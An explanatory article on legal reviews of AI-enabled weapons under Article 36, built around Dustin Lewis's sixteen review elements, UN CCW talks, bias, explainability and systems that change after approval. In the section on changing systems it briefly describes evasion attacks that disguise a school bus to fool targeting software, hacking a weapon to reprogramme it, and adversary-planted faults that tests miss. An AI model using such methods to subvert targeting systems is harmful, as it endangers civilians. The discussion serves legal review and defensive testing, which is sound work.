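# Dustin Lewis and Harvard's PILAC on the legal review of AI weapons

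## The duty to review new weapons and the origin of Lewis's list

In a legal review of a weapon, a state determines whether using that weapon would break international law. For most states, the duty to conduct these reviews comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Reviewers, who may be officials, military lawyers or committees, work mainly with international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Artificial intelligence makes their task harder because the behaviour of an AI-enabled weapon depends on data and software that no one can inspect the way they would inspect a shell. In March 2019, Dustin Lewis, a researcher at the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC), published a list of sixteen elements that reviewers of such weapons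 might consider.

### Article 36 and its terms

Article 36, which is one sentence long, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", under the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that party. The drafters did not define the key terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the international lawyer Russell Buchan (2026) says this omission has caused considerable disagreement among states and scholars.

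A weapon is widely understood to be an instrument with which forces can carry out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Some states, including France and Germany, also count cyber operations that disable a network or delete data without physical damage as attacks, so for them software can be a weapon. States generally extend the term to weapon systems, meaning a weapon and its integral parts. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a missile system with a targeting sensor installed, where a reviewer has to consider the sensor along with the missile. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming projectile to intercepting it.

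A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. The status of decision-support software, which recommends targets but leaves the decision to a human, depends largely on this category. The distinction between weapons and means matters in practice for the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally. A method of warfare is the general way in which forces use a weapon or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones, and does not include the tactics of a particular unit on a particular day. A weapon already in service can count as "new" again after a material change.

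The four terms cover the different ways a weapon can enter a state's arsenal. Study and development refer to the state's own research and engineering, acquisition includes purchases, and adoption is the decision to take a weapon into service. A state that buys a finished drone abroad must still review it, even though the state did none of the research or development.

The phrase "some or all circumstances" allows two kinds of adverse finding. If every use of the weapon would be unlawful, the state must not use it. If only some uses would be, the state can field it under restrictions. For AI-enabled systems, Buchan suggests restrictions such as defensive use only, use only in stable and predictable environments, or direct human control at all times. If such limits are technically impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

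### How a review proceeds

Article 36 prescribes no procedure. Some states have standing committees, others could convene one when needed, and a single defence official may do the work alone. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could conduct a review, though with AI they may lack the technical knowledge. A reviewer must understand the training process, the test results and the likely effects well enough to apply the law to them, but need not be an engineer.

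A reviewer usually begins by asking whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and whether it is new. If so, the reviewer looks for a rule that specifically bans it. Treaties prohibit chemical weapons and blinding lasers, for example, and many states have renounced anti-personnel mines. Each state is bound only by the rules that apply to it, so two states can review the same device and lawfully reach different results.

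Most AI-enabled weapons will pass that check, since no treaty bans them as a class. The reviewer then turns to the general rules of IHL, which forbid weapons whose nature is to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. They also forbid inherently indiscriminate weapons, which forces cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. A weapon that passes these tests may still need restrictions so that its users can distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions in attack.

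A hypothetical munition circles over an area and strikes vehicles that its software recognises as tanks. No treaty mentions it by name, and its explosive charge is ordinary, so it raises no unusual problem under the rule on unnecessary suffering. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the recognition software and the places where a commander might use the munition. A reviewer could approve it for use in open desert but not in towns.

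### Who owes a review, and who carries one out

More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a figure of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct the reviews required by Article 36. He infers that many parties probably do not meet their obligation. The figure comes from a 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths, so it is old, and it includes only reviews that outsiders know about. States tend to review weapons in secret and classify the results, so the real number may well be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to match the number of parties.

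The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Protocol. Whether they must review new weapons depends partly on customary law, which binds states through general practice accepted as law, whether or not they have signed a treaty. One argument for a customary duty starts from the Protocol's large membership. The International Court of Justice has reasoned that very widespread and representative participation in a treaty can help to create a parallel customary rule. The argument is stronger when successive treaties contain the same duty, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already contained a form of the review obligation.

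The record of compliance, however, counts against a customary duty, as does the conduct of states outside the treaty. Lawyers give that conduct particular weight because a party that reviews its weapons may simply be obeying the treaty. Buchan finds only two non-parties known to conduct reviews, Israel and the United States. The US Department of Defense does so as a matter of policy, and the United States has told UN experts that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a customary obligation. These reviews are poor evidence of custom because neither state acknowledges a duty to conduct them.

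Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said in 2019 that this also requires them to review new weapons. Buchan agrees, because a state can hardly ensure respect for the law while giving its forces weapons that cannot be used in compliance with it. The resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It requires a review only before a weapon is fielded, not at the research stage, and only against IHL, not the rest of international law. If the argument is right, the United States must review new weapons before deploying them, even on its own view of customary law.

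### PILAC, the war algorithm and the 2018 workshop

Lewis came to legal reviews from a broader project on accountability. While states were debating "autonomous weapon systems" without an agreed definition, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) proposed starting instead from the "war algorithm" in *War-Algorithm Accountability*. The term covers any algorithm that is written in computer code, that a built system can put into effect, and that could play a part in armed conflict. They were concerned with a system's capability to help make and carry out a decision without further human intervention, whether or not the system was a weapon.

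The concept of a war algorithm therefore includes software that plans air operations or looks for network intrusions. This breadth is useful for studying accountability but less useful for deciding what Article 36 covers, because a war algorithm may be neither a weapon nor a means or method of warfare.

PILAC concluded its 2016 report by identifying two main formal routes to accountability in international law, the responsibility of states for wrongful acts and the criminal responsibility of individuals, and observed that both are rare in practice. It therefore also considered less conventional methods, such as building legal rules into technical architectures. It left open whether an algorithm could ever make certain judgments that IHL requires, such as presuming that a person is a civilian in case of doubt and assessing whether expected civilian harm is excessive. Both concerns appear again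 in the sixteen elements. The term "war algorithm" remained in use after the project's first phase. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), an article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, draws lessons for AI from reviews of cyber weapons. Lewis, now PILAC's research director, has also continued to work on the subject. In April 2026 he joined an ICRC expert exchange in Kyiv on reviewing weapons whose development and modification are decentralised.

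The list came from a December 2018 workshop at Harvard Law School on AI and the international law of armed conflict. PILAC sponsored the workshop with the ICRC's delegation for the United States and Canada and the Stockton Center for International Law at the US Naval War College. One session covered legal reviews, and Lewis wrote it up as *Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence* for the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog. The blog's posts do not represent the ICRC's position.

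### What Lewis argued before listing anything

AI has no generally recognised definition, so Lewis begins by setting the scope of his post as "AI-related techniques or tools". He draws on the computer scientist Barbara Grosz to describe the science behind them, in which researchers work out the structures and processes of intelligent behaviour, then build models, algorithms and systems that embody that understanding. The methods may rest on logic, probability or statistical patterns in data. This description covers old targeting programs made of hand-written rules as well as neural networks.

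Lewis cites the rapporteur of the committee that drafted the review provisions, according to whom a state's determination that a weapon is lawful or unlawful is not binding internationally. Parties must still make the determination. Lewis says states are expected not to develop or adopt weapons without at least a careful examination of their legality.

Lewis suggests that how well one state reviews its weapons matters to other states because it can affect trust, which seemed to be lacking among at least some technologically advanced states. Robust reviews might help states to obey the law and also "foster normative stability and augment trust". However, Buchan reports scepticism about whether states conduct rigorous reviews, or any at all, and a rival has no reason to be reassured by a secret document. Trust would have to come from what states disclose about their procedures. France has proposed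 that states exchange such information, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a process to develop common good practices on legal reviews, among other safeguards.

A review also needs legal rules to apply. Lawyers call the rules that define lawful conduct "primary norms," and Lewis gives three examples of disagreement about them.

One concerns civilians who take a direct part in hostilities and so lose their immunity from attack. States broadly accept the principle, but the US Department of Defense, in its *Law of War Manual*, holds that the Protocol's wording does not fully match customary law. Such differences directly affect the test that software must pass if it helps identify people as targets.

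Another question concerns human rights law, which traditionally permits much less death and destruction than IHL does. All states agree that a review must consider IHL, but in 2019 some were still asking whether it should also consider human rights law. Lewis understood the United Kingdom to be one of them. The text of Article 36 favours inclusion, since it refers to any applicable rule of international law, and Buchan reads it that way. Article 36 does not resolve the harder question of how much human rights law requires during an armed conflict.

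The last example was a possible new norm for autonomous weapons. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate for a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of these weapons. Other states replied that existing IHL was enough.

### The UN talks by late 2026

That argument has continued under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that make decisions by consensus. In 2023 they instructed a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its legal nature. In September 2025, 42 countries backed a joint statement in support of moving on to negotiations, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of countries in support above 70 a year later.

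Legal reviews were among the points in dispute. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provided in language close to Article 36 that states "should" conduct them "in addition to their legal obligations". It also called for a review of modifications with a significant impact on a weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a few participants objected that the draft turned obligations into recommendations. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, reminded the experts that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal duty.

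By 4 September, the day the group adopted its report, the wording had become stronger. In an automatic United Nations transcript from a few hours before adoption, Turkey's delegate lists the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must". Turkey accepted the word on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own existing obligations, and that Turkey's consent did not acknowledge any rule of customary law. The stronger verb therefore adds little support to the argument that the duty is part of customary law.

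The report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system may matter more to reviewers. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL:Talk!, the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new phrase could cover much looser networks, in which the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it change from one engagement to the next. Assets that are neither weapons nor means of warfare might then need an Article 36 review merely because they can feed data to an autonomous weapon. The group's chair maintained that the old and new phrases mean the same, and called the description a working one. The description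 does not amend Article 36, so it would widen the scope of reviews only if states adopted it in them.

The report went to a CCW review conference in November. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text understated the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, while Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, formally proposed negotiations.

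Løvold (2026) describes the final night of the UN talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a report in a publication of the advocacy group Lex International. At around two in the morning on 21 November, the draft on the screen still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the quoted phrase, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase had been removed. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives 2028 as the date for a possible accord, with no commitment that it will be binding. Reviewers still have no agreed treaty norm specific to autonomous weapons, and must work from the general rules that Lewis's list took as its background.

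## Eleven elements on human responsibility, explanation and design

Lewis's sixteen elements, in the order of the post on the ICRC's blog, concern (1) legal agency, (2) attributability, (3) explainability, (4) reconstructability, (5) proxies, (6) human intent and human knowledge, (7) normative inversion, (8) value decisions and normative judgments, (9) ongoing monitoring, (10) deactivation and/or additional review, (11) critical safety features, (12) improvisation, (13) representations, (14) biases, (15) dependencies, and (16) predictive maintenance.

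Lewis cautions that the order implies no ranking, that some elements may overlap, and that the list is far from exhaustive. Lewis also takes no position on whether international law already obliges states to consider any of the elements. In the post, Lewis gives each element one sentence and rarely names a legal rule. The three groups below and most of the rules and evidence matched to each element do not come from Lewis. The remaining five elements, on monitoring, deactivation, safety features, improvisation and predictive maintenance, mainly concern systems after approval.

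### The human role

Legal agency is the capacity to carry out a legal obligation on a state's behalf, and Lewis wants reviewers to check that humans keep it when forces use the weapon. In *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War* (2022), Lewis argues that existing international law presupposes human agents, including engineers, operators, commanders and legal advisers. Article 57 of the Protocol gives the element some support, because it places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A reviewer could ask for a chart of every step from the first sensor reading to the strike, showing who decides at each step, what information and time they have, and what power they have to stop the process.

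Attributability means that someone can trace a use of the weapon to a state and to an individual, such as a commander. Tracing it to a state is rarely difficult, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, with or without AI, but contractors can complicate this. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) consider a company that supplies an AI platform and cloud services to a defence ministry. If the company acts on the ministry's instructions or under its direction or control, its conduct counts as the state's. Individual responsibility is harder to preserve, because criminal law requires a person who committed the act or a commander responsible for subordinates, and software does not count as a subordinate. Useful evidence would include the supplier's contract, the chain of command and a record of who can change the model or its settings.

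Human intent and knowledge matter most in criminal law. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor generally has to prove both. A state can breach IHL without either. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that a negligent failure to take precautions may be enough for a breach. A system that does not show its uncertainty could therefore lead to an unlawful attack for which no one is criminally responsible.

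Sari and Evans analyze a fictional case from a toolkit that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to develop. A commander orders an urgent strike on the recommendation of an AI system whose data or analysis about civilian movements is flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The legal test is what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time, so the harm alone does not make the decision unlawful. But the system did not flag its uncertainty or give a clear rationale. Sari and Evans conclude that a commander who relied on it without understanding its reasons or considering other available information would have violated the law. A reviewer can look for the same weakness in advance by examining the operator's display and testing whether trained operators know how often the system is wrong.

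The element on value decisions and normative judgments is the most contested of the four, because Lewis would have reviewers check that only humans make them. Its clearest legal basis is the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and Sari and Evans agree that no formula can weigh them. But they hold that humans may delegate legal as well as factual determinations to machines, unless a rule expressly or implicitly precludes it. They think the legality of delegating a task depends on whether the machine performs it lawfully and people use the output lawfully.

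For now, this disagreement has little practical effect on proportionality judgments. A commander could let software estimate how many civilians are near a target and still personally decide whether their deaths would be excessive. The two positions differ more on narrower legal questions, such as whether a particular vehicle is a military objective. In either case, a reviewer could ask the developer to list every threshold in the software that reflects a value judgment, such as a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, and say who set each one.

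### Explanation and reconstruction

Explainability and reconstructability both concern what people can find out about a use of the weapon, but a system can have one without the other. If engineers keep every input and the exact version of a model, they may be able to replay a strike and get the same output without being able to explain it.

No rule of IHL expressly requires an explainable weapon. The element is based on the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, since a commander who does not know the basis for a recommendation will struggle to judge whether to trust it. Explainability also affects the review itself. Buchan imagines a weapon that distinguishes combatants from civilians very successfully in tests, although no one has a sound technical explanation for its success. He warns that such compliance "may be more luck than judgement". For example,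 the software in a tank-hunting munition might have learned to recognise the sand around the tanks in its training images, in which case it would pass every test in the desert but fail elsewhere.

Trusting an AI model is only partly like trusting a soldier. No one can inspect a soldier's brain either, but commanders know from long experience when soldiers tend to make mistakes. A model can fail on an image that a child would find easy.

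A reviewer can sometimes manage without a full explanation of how a model works if the tests cover the conditions of use. Buchan describes an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable terrain and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. An explanation becomes more valuable when forces may meet untested conditions. Developers could help by changing the background of test images, or covering parts of the images, to see which features determine the result.

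Lewis's longest definition is of reconstructability, the capacity to piece together the inputs, functions, dependencies and outputs of the computational components, and to establish who adopted them, during and after each use. Lewis suggests, as a possible guidepost, that a court should be able to scrutinise the use. The legal basis is states' duty to bring people suspected of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions to justice, which is hard to do without records. A developer could demonstrate the capacity by reconstructing a test engagement from stored data alone, including the model version, the sensor readings, any warnings and the operator's actions. Even good records may never reach a court. Lewis warned in 2022 of a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds technical opacity.

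### The design of the computation

A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for something the software cannot observe directly. Sensors cannot detect membership of an armed group, so designers choose signs such as phone use, movement patterns or carrying a rifle. Lewis wants reviewers to assess whether computational components may serve as proxies for legally relevant characteristics at all.

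The element matters legally because the principle of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at lawful targets, but experts disagree about how specific a target profile must be. According to SIPRI, some find broad profiles difficult to reconcile with the individual, context-dependent assessment that distinction requires, while others think IHL leaves the parties to a conflict wide discretion. SIPRI says this discretion does not cover unreasonable criteria that cause foreseeable and systematic errors. A reviewer would therefore want to know which legal characteristic each proxy stands for, who chose the proxy, and how often it fails to match that characteristic where the weapon is meant to be used.

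Representations are "the configurations of the models and their features", including the categories a model can assign to what it detects. A model with only the categories "armed" and "unarmed" cannot identify an armed person as surrendering, although IHL forbids attacks on people who surrender. At a SIPRI workshop in February 2025, experts discussed a hypothetical munition programmed not to engage people who raised both arms above their heads. Several participants objected that gestures of surrender vary with context and culture. Surrender is also rare in combat, so datasets often contain too few examples of it. A reviewer would benefit from seeing the full list of categories, the labelling instructions and separate test results for surrendering and wounded people.

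SIPRI uses "bias" to mean an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. It can cause a system to mistake civilians for fighters or to overlook them. If the training data contain few wheelchair users, for instance, software may miss them when estimating how many civilians are near a target, and the commander will underestimate the expected harm. Data also go out of date. SIPRI cites a rise in the share of people with disabilities from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict.

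The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions all bear on such errors. IHL also prohibits discrimination, which it calls "adverse distinction", but it is unclear whether that rule applies to targeting. A reviewer can ask for error rates by group and compare the training data with the population where forces will use the system. Buchan is also concerned that incomplete, synthetic or biased training data may cause a system to behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. However, collecting better data may require more surveillance of local people.

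Dependencies are how computational components rely on one another. They matter legally because two sources independently confirm a target only if one can be right when the other is wrong. Many military systems build on foundation models, large general-purpose models from private companies, so several of a state's tools could share the same flaw. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) observes that companies hold much of the information reviewers need, and that trade secrets and fear of liability may limit a state's access to it. At a minimum, a reviewer needs a map of the components and their data sources, with test results showing what happens when each one fails.

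### One classifier, three different faults

A hypothetical classifier can show how proxies, bias and normative inversion differ. Of 10,000 people in an area, 100 are fighters and 9,900 are civilians. The classifier is right 95% of the time for both groups, so it correctly flags 95 fighters and wrongly flags 495 civilians. The supplier can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, yet about 84% of the 590 people flagged are civilians, because civilians so heavily outnumber fighters in the area.

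In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) give the example of a classifier that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of a fighter, although migrant workers may also rely on them. The reviewer has to decide whether this proxy is good enough evidence of a person's legal status, and would have to do so even if the errors fell evenly on all civilians.

Bias concerns how the errors are distributed among groups. If 1,000 of the civilians are migrant workers, the classifier might wrongly flag 300 of them and 195 of the other 8,900 civilians. The total is still 495 and the overall accuracy still 95%, so a reviewer who sees only those figures will miss that the classifier is nearly 14 times as likely to flag a migrant worker as any other civilian.

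Normative inversion concerns what the system presumes when the evidence is inconclusive. Article 50 of the Protocol requires parties to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Lewis's example of an inversion is a system that starts by assuming forces may attack anyone. The classifier's list of 590 people is 84% civilian, so there is ample doubt about everyone on it. If the software sends them all to a weapon as targets unless an operator clears them, it reverses the presumption, even if its proxies are good and its errors are evenly distributed. To detect an inversion, a reviewer could ask how the system treats people it has no data on, and what happens if the operator does nothing.

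A second, equally accurate check whose errors were independent of the classifier's would leave about 90 fighters and 25 civilians on the list, so fighters would make up about 78% of it. Dependencies matter because a check that used the same phone data might remove hardly any civilians.

Grimal and Pollard (2020), writing about civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, challenge the ICRC's assertion that doubt must lead to a presumption of civilian status. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt*, a post from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, defends the presumption as a delicate rule that belligerents could destroy by blurring the line between civilians and combatants. A state that accepted Grimal and Pollard's criticism would review the classifier against a less demanding rule.

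### Which elements belong in a legal review

Buchan holds that Article 36 requires only a legal review, not a technical review of a weapon's efficiency, an ethical review or a policy review of when to use it. Some of Lewis's elements look vulnerable to this objection. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, includes "understanding" and "bias and harm mitigation" among its five ethical principles for military AI. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions in the ministry's guidance and only three on legal ones, and argue that it should distinguish between the two.

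Normative inversion passes Buchan's test most clearly, at least for parties to the Protocol, because a system that reverses the presumption breaks a rule in ordinary use. Proxies, representations and biases pass where they make unlawful attacks foreseeable. Explainability and dependencies provide evidence of how a weapon will behave, though they are not themselves legal standards. Buchan's position allows for such evidence, since he expects technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure.

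Attributability, reconstructability, and human intent and knowledge have a weaker basis in the duty to review weapons. The reviewer has to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use, and no general rule prohibits a weapon merely because its use would be hard to prosecute or because, like an artillery shell, it keeps no record. These elements have a better basis in the duty to ensure respect for IHL under common Article 1, which Goussac and Liivoja interpret as requiring reasonable steps to prevent violations. The status of legal agency and the reservation of value judgments to humans depends on whether Lewis is right about existing law. If IHL requires human agents, a weapon that displaces them fails the review on legal grounds.

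A commenter on the ICRC blog post thought that many of the elements fell within each state's prerogative to decide how it conducts reviews. The commenter suggested that a state might consider them under the Martens Clause and then work out whether they reflect an existing legal obligation or call for a policy. Under this clause, which the Protocol repeats from older treaties, people in situations that treaties do not cover remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

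On one view, which Buchan traces to two dissenting opinions in the International Court of Justice's 1996 nuclear weapons case, states must comply with humanity and public conscience as standards in their own right. Reviewers would then have to test weapons against those standards, and reserving value judgments to humans would carry considerably more weight. Buchan rejects this view because state practice does not support it. The United States, for instance, said in 2015 that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". He regards the clause as an "interpretative device", so public conscience could influence how a reviewer interprets an open term such as "feasible", but an element would still need support from another rule before it could make a weapon unlawful.

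### Missing standards and a quiet reception

Even where an element has a firm legal basis, Lewis gives no threshold, test method or standard of compliance. A reviewer who learns that 16% of the people on a list are fighters cannot tell from the sixteen elements what percentage would be enough. The same commenter asked whether a state should require AI to match a human who does everything feasible to distinguish, or to do better.

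The law sets no number either. Sari and Evans note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The required level also varies with the circumstances. A headquarters that chooses the time and place of a strike has to verify its targets more thoroughly than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. A single threshold for all uses would therefore be hard to defend, though a state could set one for each intended use.

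There is also a gap in test methods. Goussac and Liivoja explain that established methods do not transfer easily to many AI systems, because a system may be opaque, may perform worse when conditions differ from its training data, or may contain a fault that an adversary planted and normal tests miss. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to technical verification and validation to deal with unpredictability. Better tests would still not settle how much human involvement the law should require. Goussac and Liivoja stress that a national review is a procedure for applying existing law and cannot resolve that question by itself.

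Lewis's short blog post understandably lacks a detailed method, but reviewers had little other guidance. Article 36 (2016), a British advocacy group named after the provision, reported that no established international standards for weapon reviews existed, although the ICRC had produced guidelines. It added that states may focus narrowly on explicit prohibitions. Reviewers who did so would not consider most of Lewis's elements.

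No state is known to have adopted the list, and there is little public sign that scholars have taken it up. Published criticism hardly extends beyond the comments under the post, and Buchan's article on AI and Article 36 does not cite the list. The ICRC's blog placed the post among its most read of 2019, so obscurity does not fully explain the lack of response. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since a state could use all sixteen elements in its reviews without outsiders learning of it.

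## Reviewing systems that change after approval

A legal review works best on a weapon that stays the same. If a state tests a batch of artillery shells and approves the design, later shells from the same production line will behave much like those it tested. But a learning system's behaviour can change after its review, because it continues to train or because developers retrain it. Even software that never changes can become unreliable when forces use it somewhere new or when the enemy works out how to fool it.

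### How a reviewed system changes

Learning in the field is the hardest change to review, because the new behaviour appears during operations, before anyone has tested it. Buchan notes that some commentators call systems that learn this way "unpredictable by design". Two copies of the same weapon could also learn different things on different fronts, so a review of one would no longer cover the other. In *Safety net or tangled web* (2019), a post in the same ICRC blog series as Lewis's list, Netta Goussac argued that if a system changes how it functions after activation, deploying it in effect invalidates the earlier review.

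That conclusion is too sweeping for some kinds of learning. If a gun's software learns only to aim further ahead of fast vehicles, its choice of targets stays the same and most of the review still holds. But the developer would have to prove that the learning cannot affect target selection, which is difficult with an opaque model. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a weapon whose opaque functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, because its user cannot control its effects. If so, the weapon would fail its first review and would not need a second.

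Retraining and software updates are easier to review because the new version exists before forces use it, but their frequency makes reviewing them difficult. Goussac expected the duty to review to arise more often with AI because software is easier to modify than hardware. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja add that AI needs repeated changes to stay safe and effective, so buying it is more like buying a service than buying goods. A single review at the time of purchase is therefore poorly suited to AI.

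Weapons software is updated more often in war. Participants at a May 2025 symposium considered an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them. US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss this scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* and think forces may sometimes have to update their software within hours. Software hurriedly updated to recognise tanks under tyres might also mistake a lorry carrying tyres for a tank.

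Sometimes the software stays the same but the conditions it operates in no longer match its training data. An adversary can cause this deliberately. In what Buchan calls an evasion attack, someone might alter a school bus's appearance so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. Attackers could also hack a system and reprogramme it to attack civilians. The weapon in use would then no longer be the one the state approved.

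A review covers a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Because armies routinely try to deceive each other's sensors, a state would have a weak argument for excluding deception from the review on that ground. A reviewer can reasonably ask for tests on disguised vehicles and altered images, although no test can cover a method of deception that nobody has invented yet.

Goussac argues that a weapon can be unpredictable both because of its design and because it interacts with surroundings that testers cannot fully simulate. Reviewers who cannot foresee the outcomes with reasonable certainty cannot determine whether the weapon's use would be unlawful. Goussac considers it crucial to ask how predictable a weapon must be, but finds no clear answer in IHL.

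### Five elements for systems in service

Five of Lewis's elements bear on this problem, but he only names them in his ICRC blog post and gives no thresholds or procedure for learning systems. For three of them (monitoring, thresholds and predictive maintenance), he asks reviewers only to assess whether the measure is feasible, and does not say what should happen if it is not.

Ongoing monitoring means observing how the computational components operate while the weapon is in use. This is difficult because forces may never learn whether a vehicle they destroyed was military, and jamming can cut the link to the weapon. A state could run every new version on a fixed set of test images to detect changes in the software, then add recent images from the front to detect changes in the surroundings.

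Monitoring achieves little unless someone has to act on the results. Thresholds for additional review and deactivation are meant to create that obligation. The system might go back to the reviewer at one level of error, and forces would stop using it at a higher level.

The ability to stop a single attack has a firmer legal basis. Article 57 of the Protocol requires parties to call off or suspend an attack once they realise that the target is not lawful or that civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC infers that users of autonomous weapons must be able to monitor them, intervene and deactivate them in time. If they cannot, the ICRC says the weapon must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup that deactivates it. It also warns that such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

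The element on critical safety features is about stopping the use of a weapon once one of those features has degraded. A loitering munition, for example, might rely on satellite navigation to stay inside a permitted area. If jamming makes its position uncertain, the munition should abort its search. The reviewer would need to know in advance which features are critical and see tests of what happens when each one fails.

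Lewis puts "improvisation" in quotation marks and does not define it. The word could refer to software that finds an unplanned way to complete a task, or to people who find a new use for a tool. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, give an example of people finding a new use. Project Maven, a US military system, began as a tool for analysing video, but its operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change of function can take a system outside its original approval and require a new review. A state could limit improvisation by locking the list of target categories so that users in the field cannot extend it, or by forbidding new uses without legal advice.

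Predictive maintenance means anticipating and preventing failures, degradation or damage. On an AI-enabled weapon, a dirty lens or a gradual fall in the model's confidence scores might be a warning sign before errors begin. IHL does not prescribe a maintenance schedule, but a reviewer who relied on tests with clean, calibrated sensors has good reason to ask how long the sensors will stay that way.

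### When the duty to review revives

States agree that some modifications require another review, but they describe the trigger differently. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that "any change in a systems' use or capability" would lead to a new review. A Belgian officer gave a narrower test in a 2016 post on the ICRC blog, saying that a modification requires a new review only if it alters the weapon's function, as an added accessory might. According to McKee and Colclough, US Army soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change a system's intended use or anticipated effects.

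*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, by Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, applies to AI a standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under this standard, "significant changes" call for a new review, but minor changes that leave operational effects unaltered do not. Vestner and Borgesano concede that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

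Buchan defends a similar test. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and in his view an existing weapon becomes new only through a material change, which reviewers must judge case by case. A state must conduct another review if it modifies software that passively defends its own networks so that it can pursue an enemy on the enemy's networks, but not if it makes a drone lighter to save fuel. Buchan therefore rejects the idea that states must review AI-enabled weapons continuously, though he accepts that an unchanged weapon can need a new review if the state's legal obligations change.

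Australia takes the broader approach in its April 2024 guide, which extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition and into service. Buchan attributes the same position to a 2023 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders. Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, divides the process into three stages in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). The first informs designers of the state's legal obligations, the second determines, before the weapon is used in conflict, whether it is lawful, and the third monitors whether it remains lawful in service.

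Copeland's main reason is that the legal risk of autonomous weapons comes more from how forces use them than from what they are. A traditional review leaves distinction, proportionality and precautions largely to commanders. When software performs part of the targeting, the reviewer must examine whether it can do so lawfully in different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Assaad and Dorsey give the more technical reason that models can change after deployment, so a single review beforehand is no longer enough.

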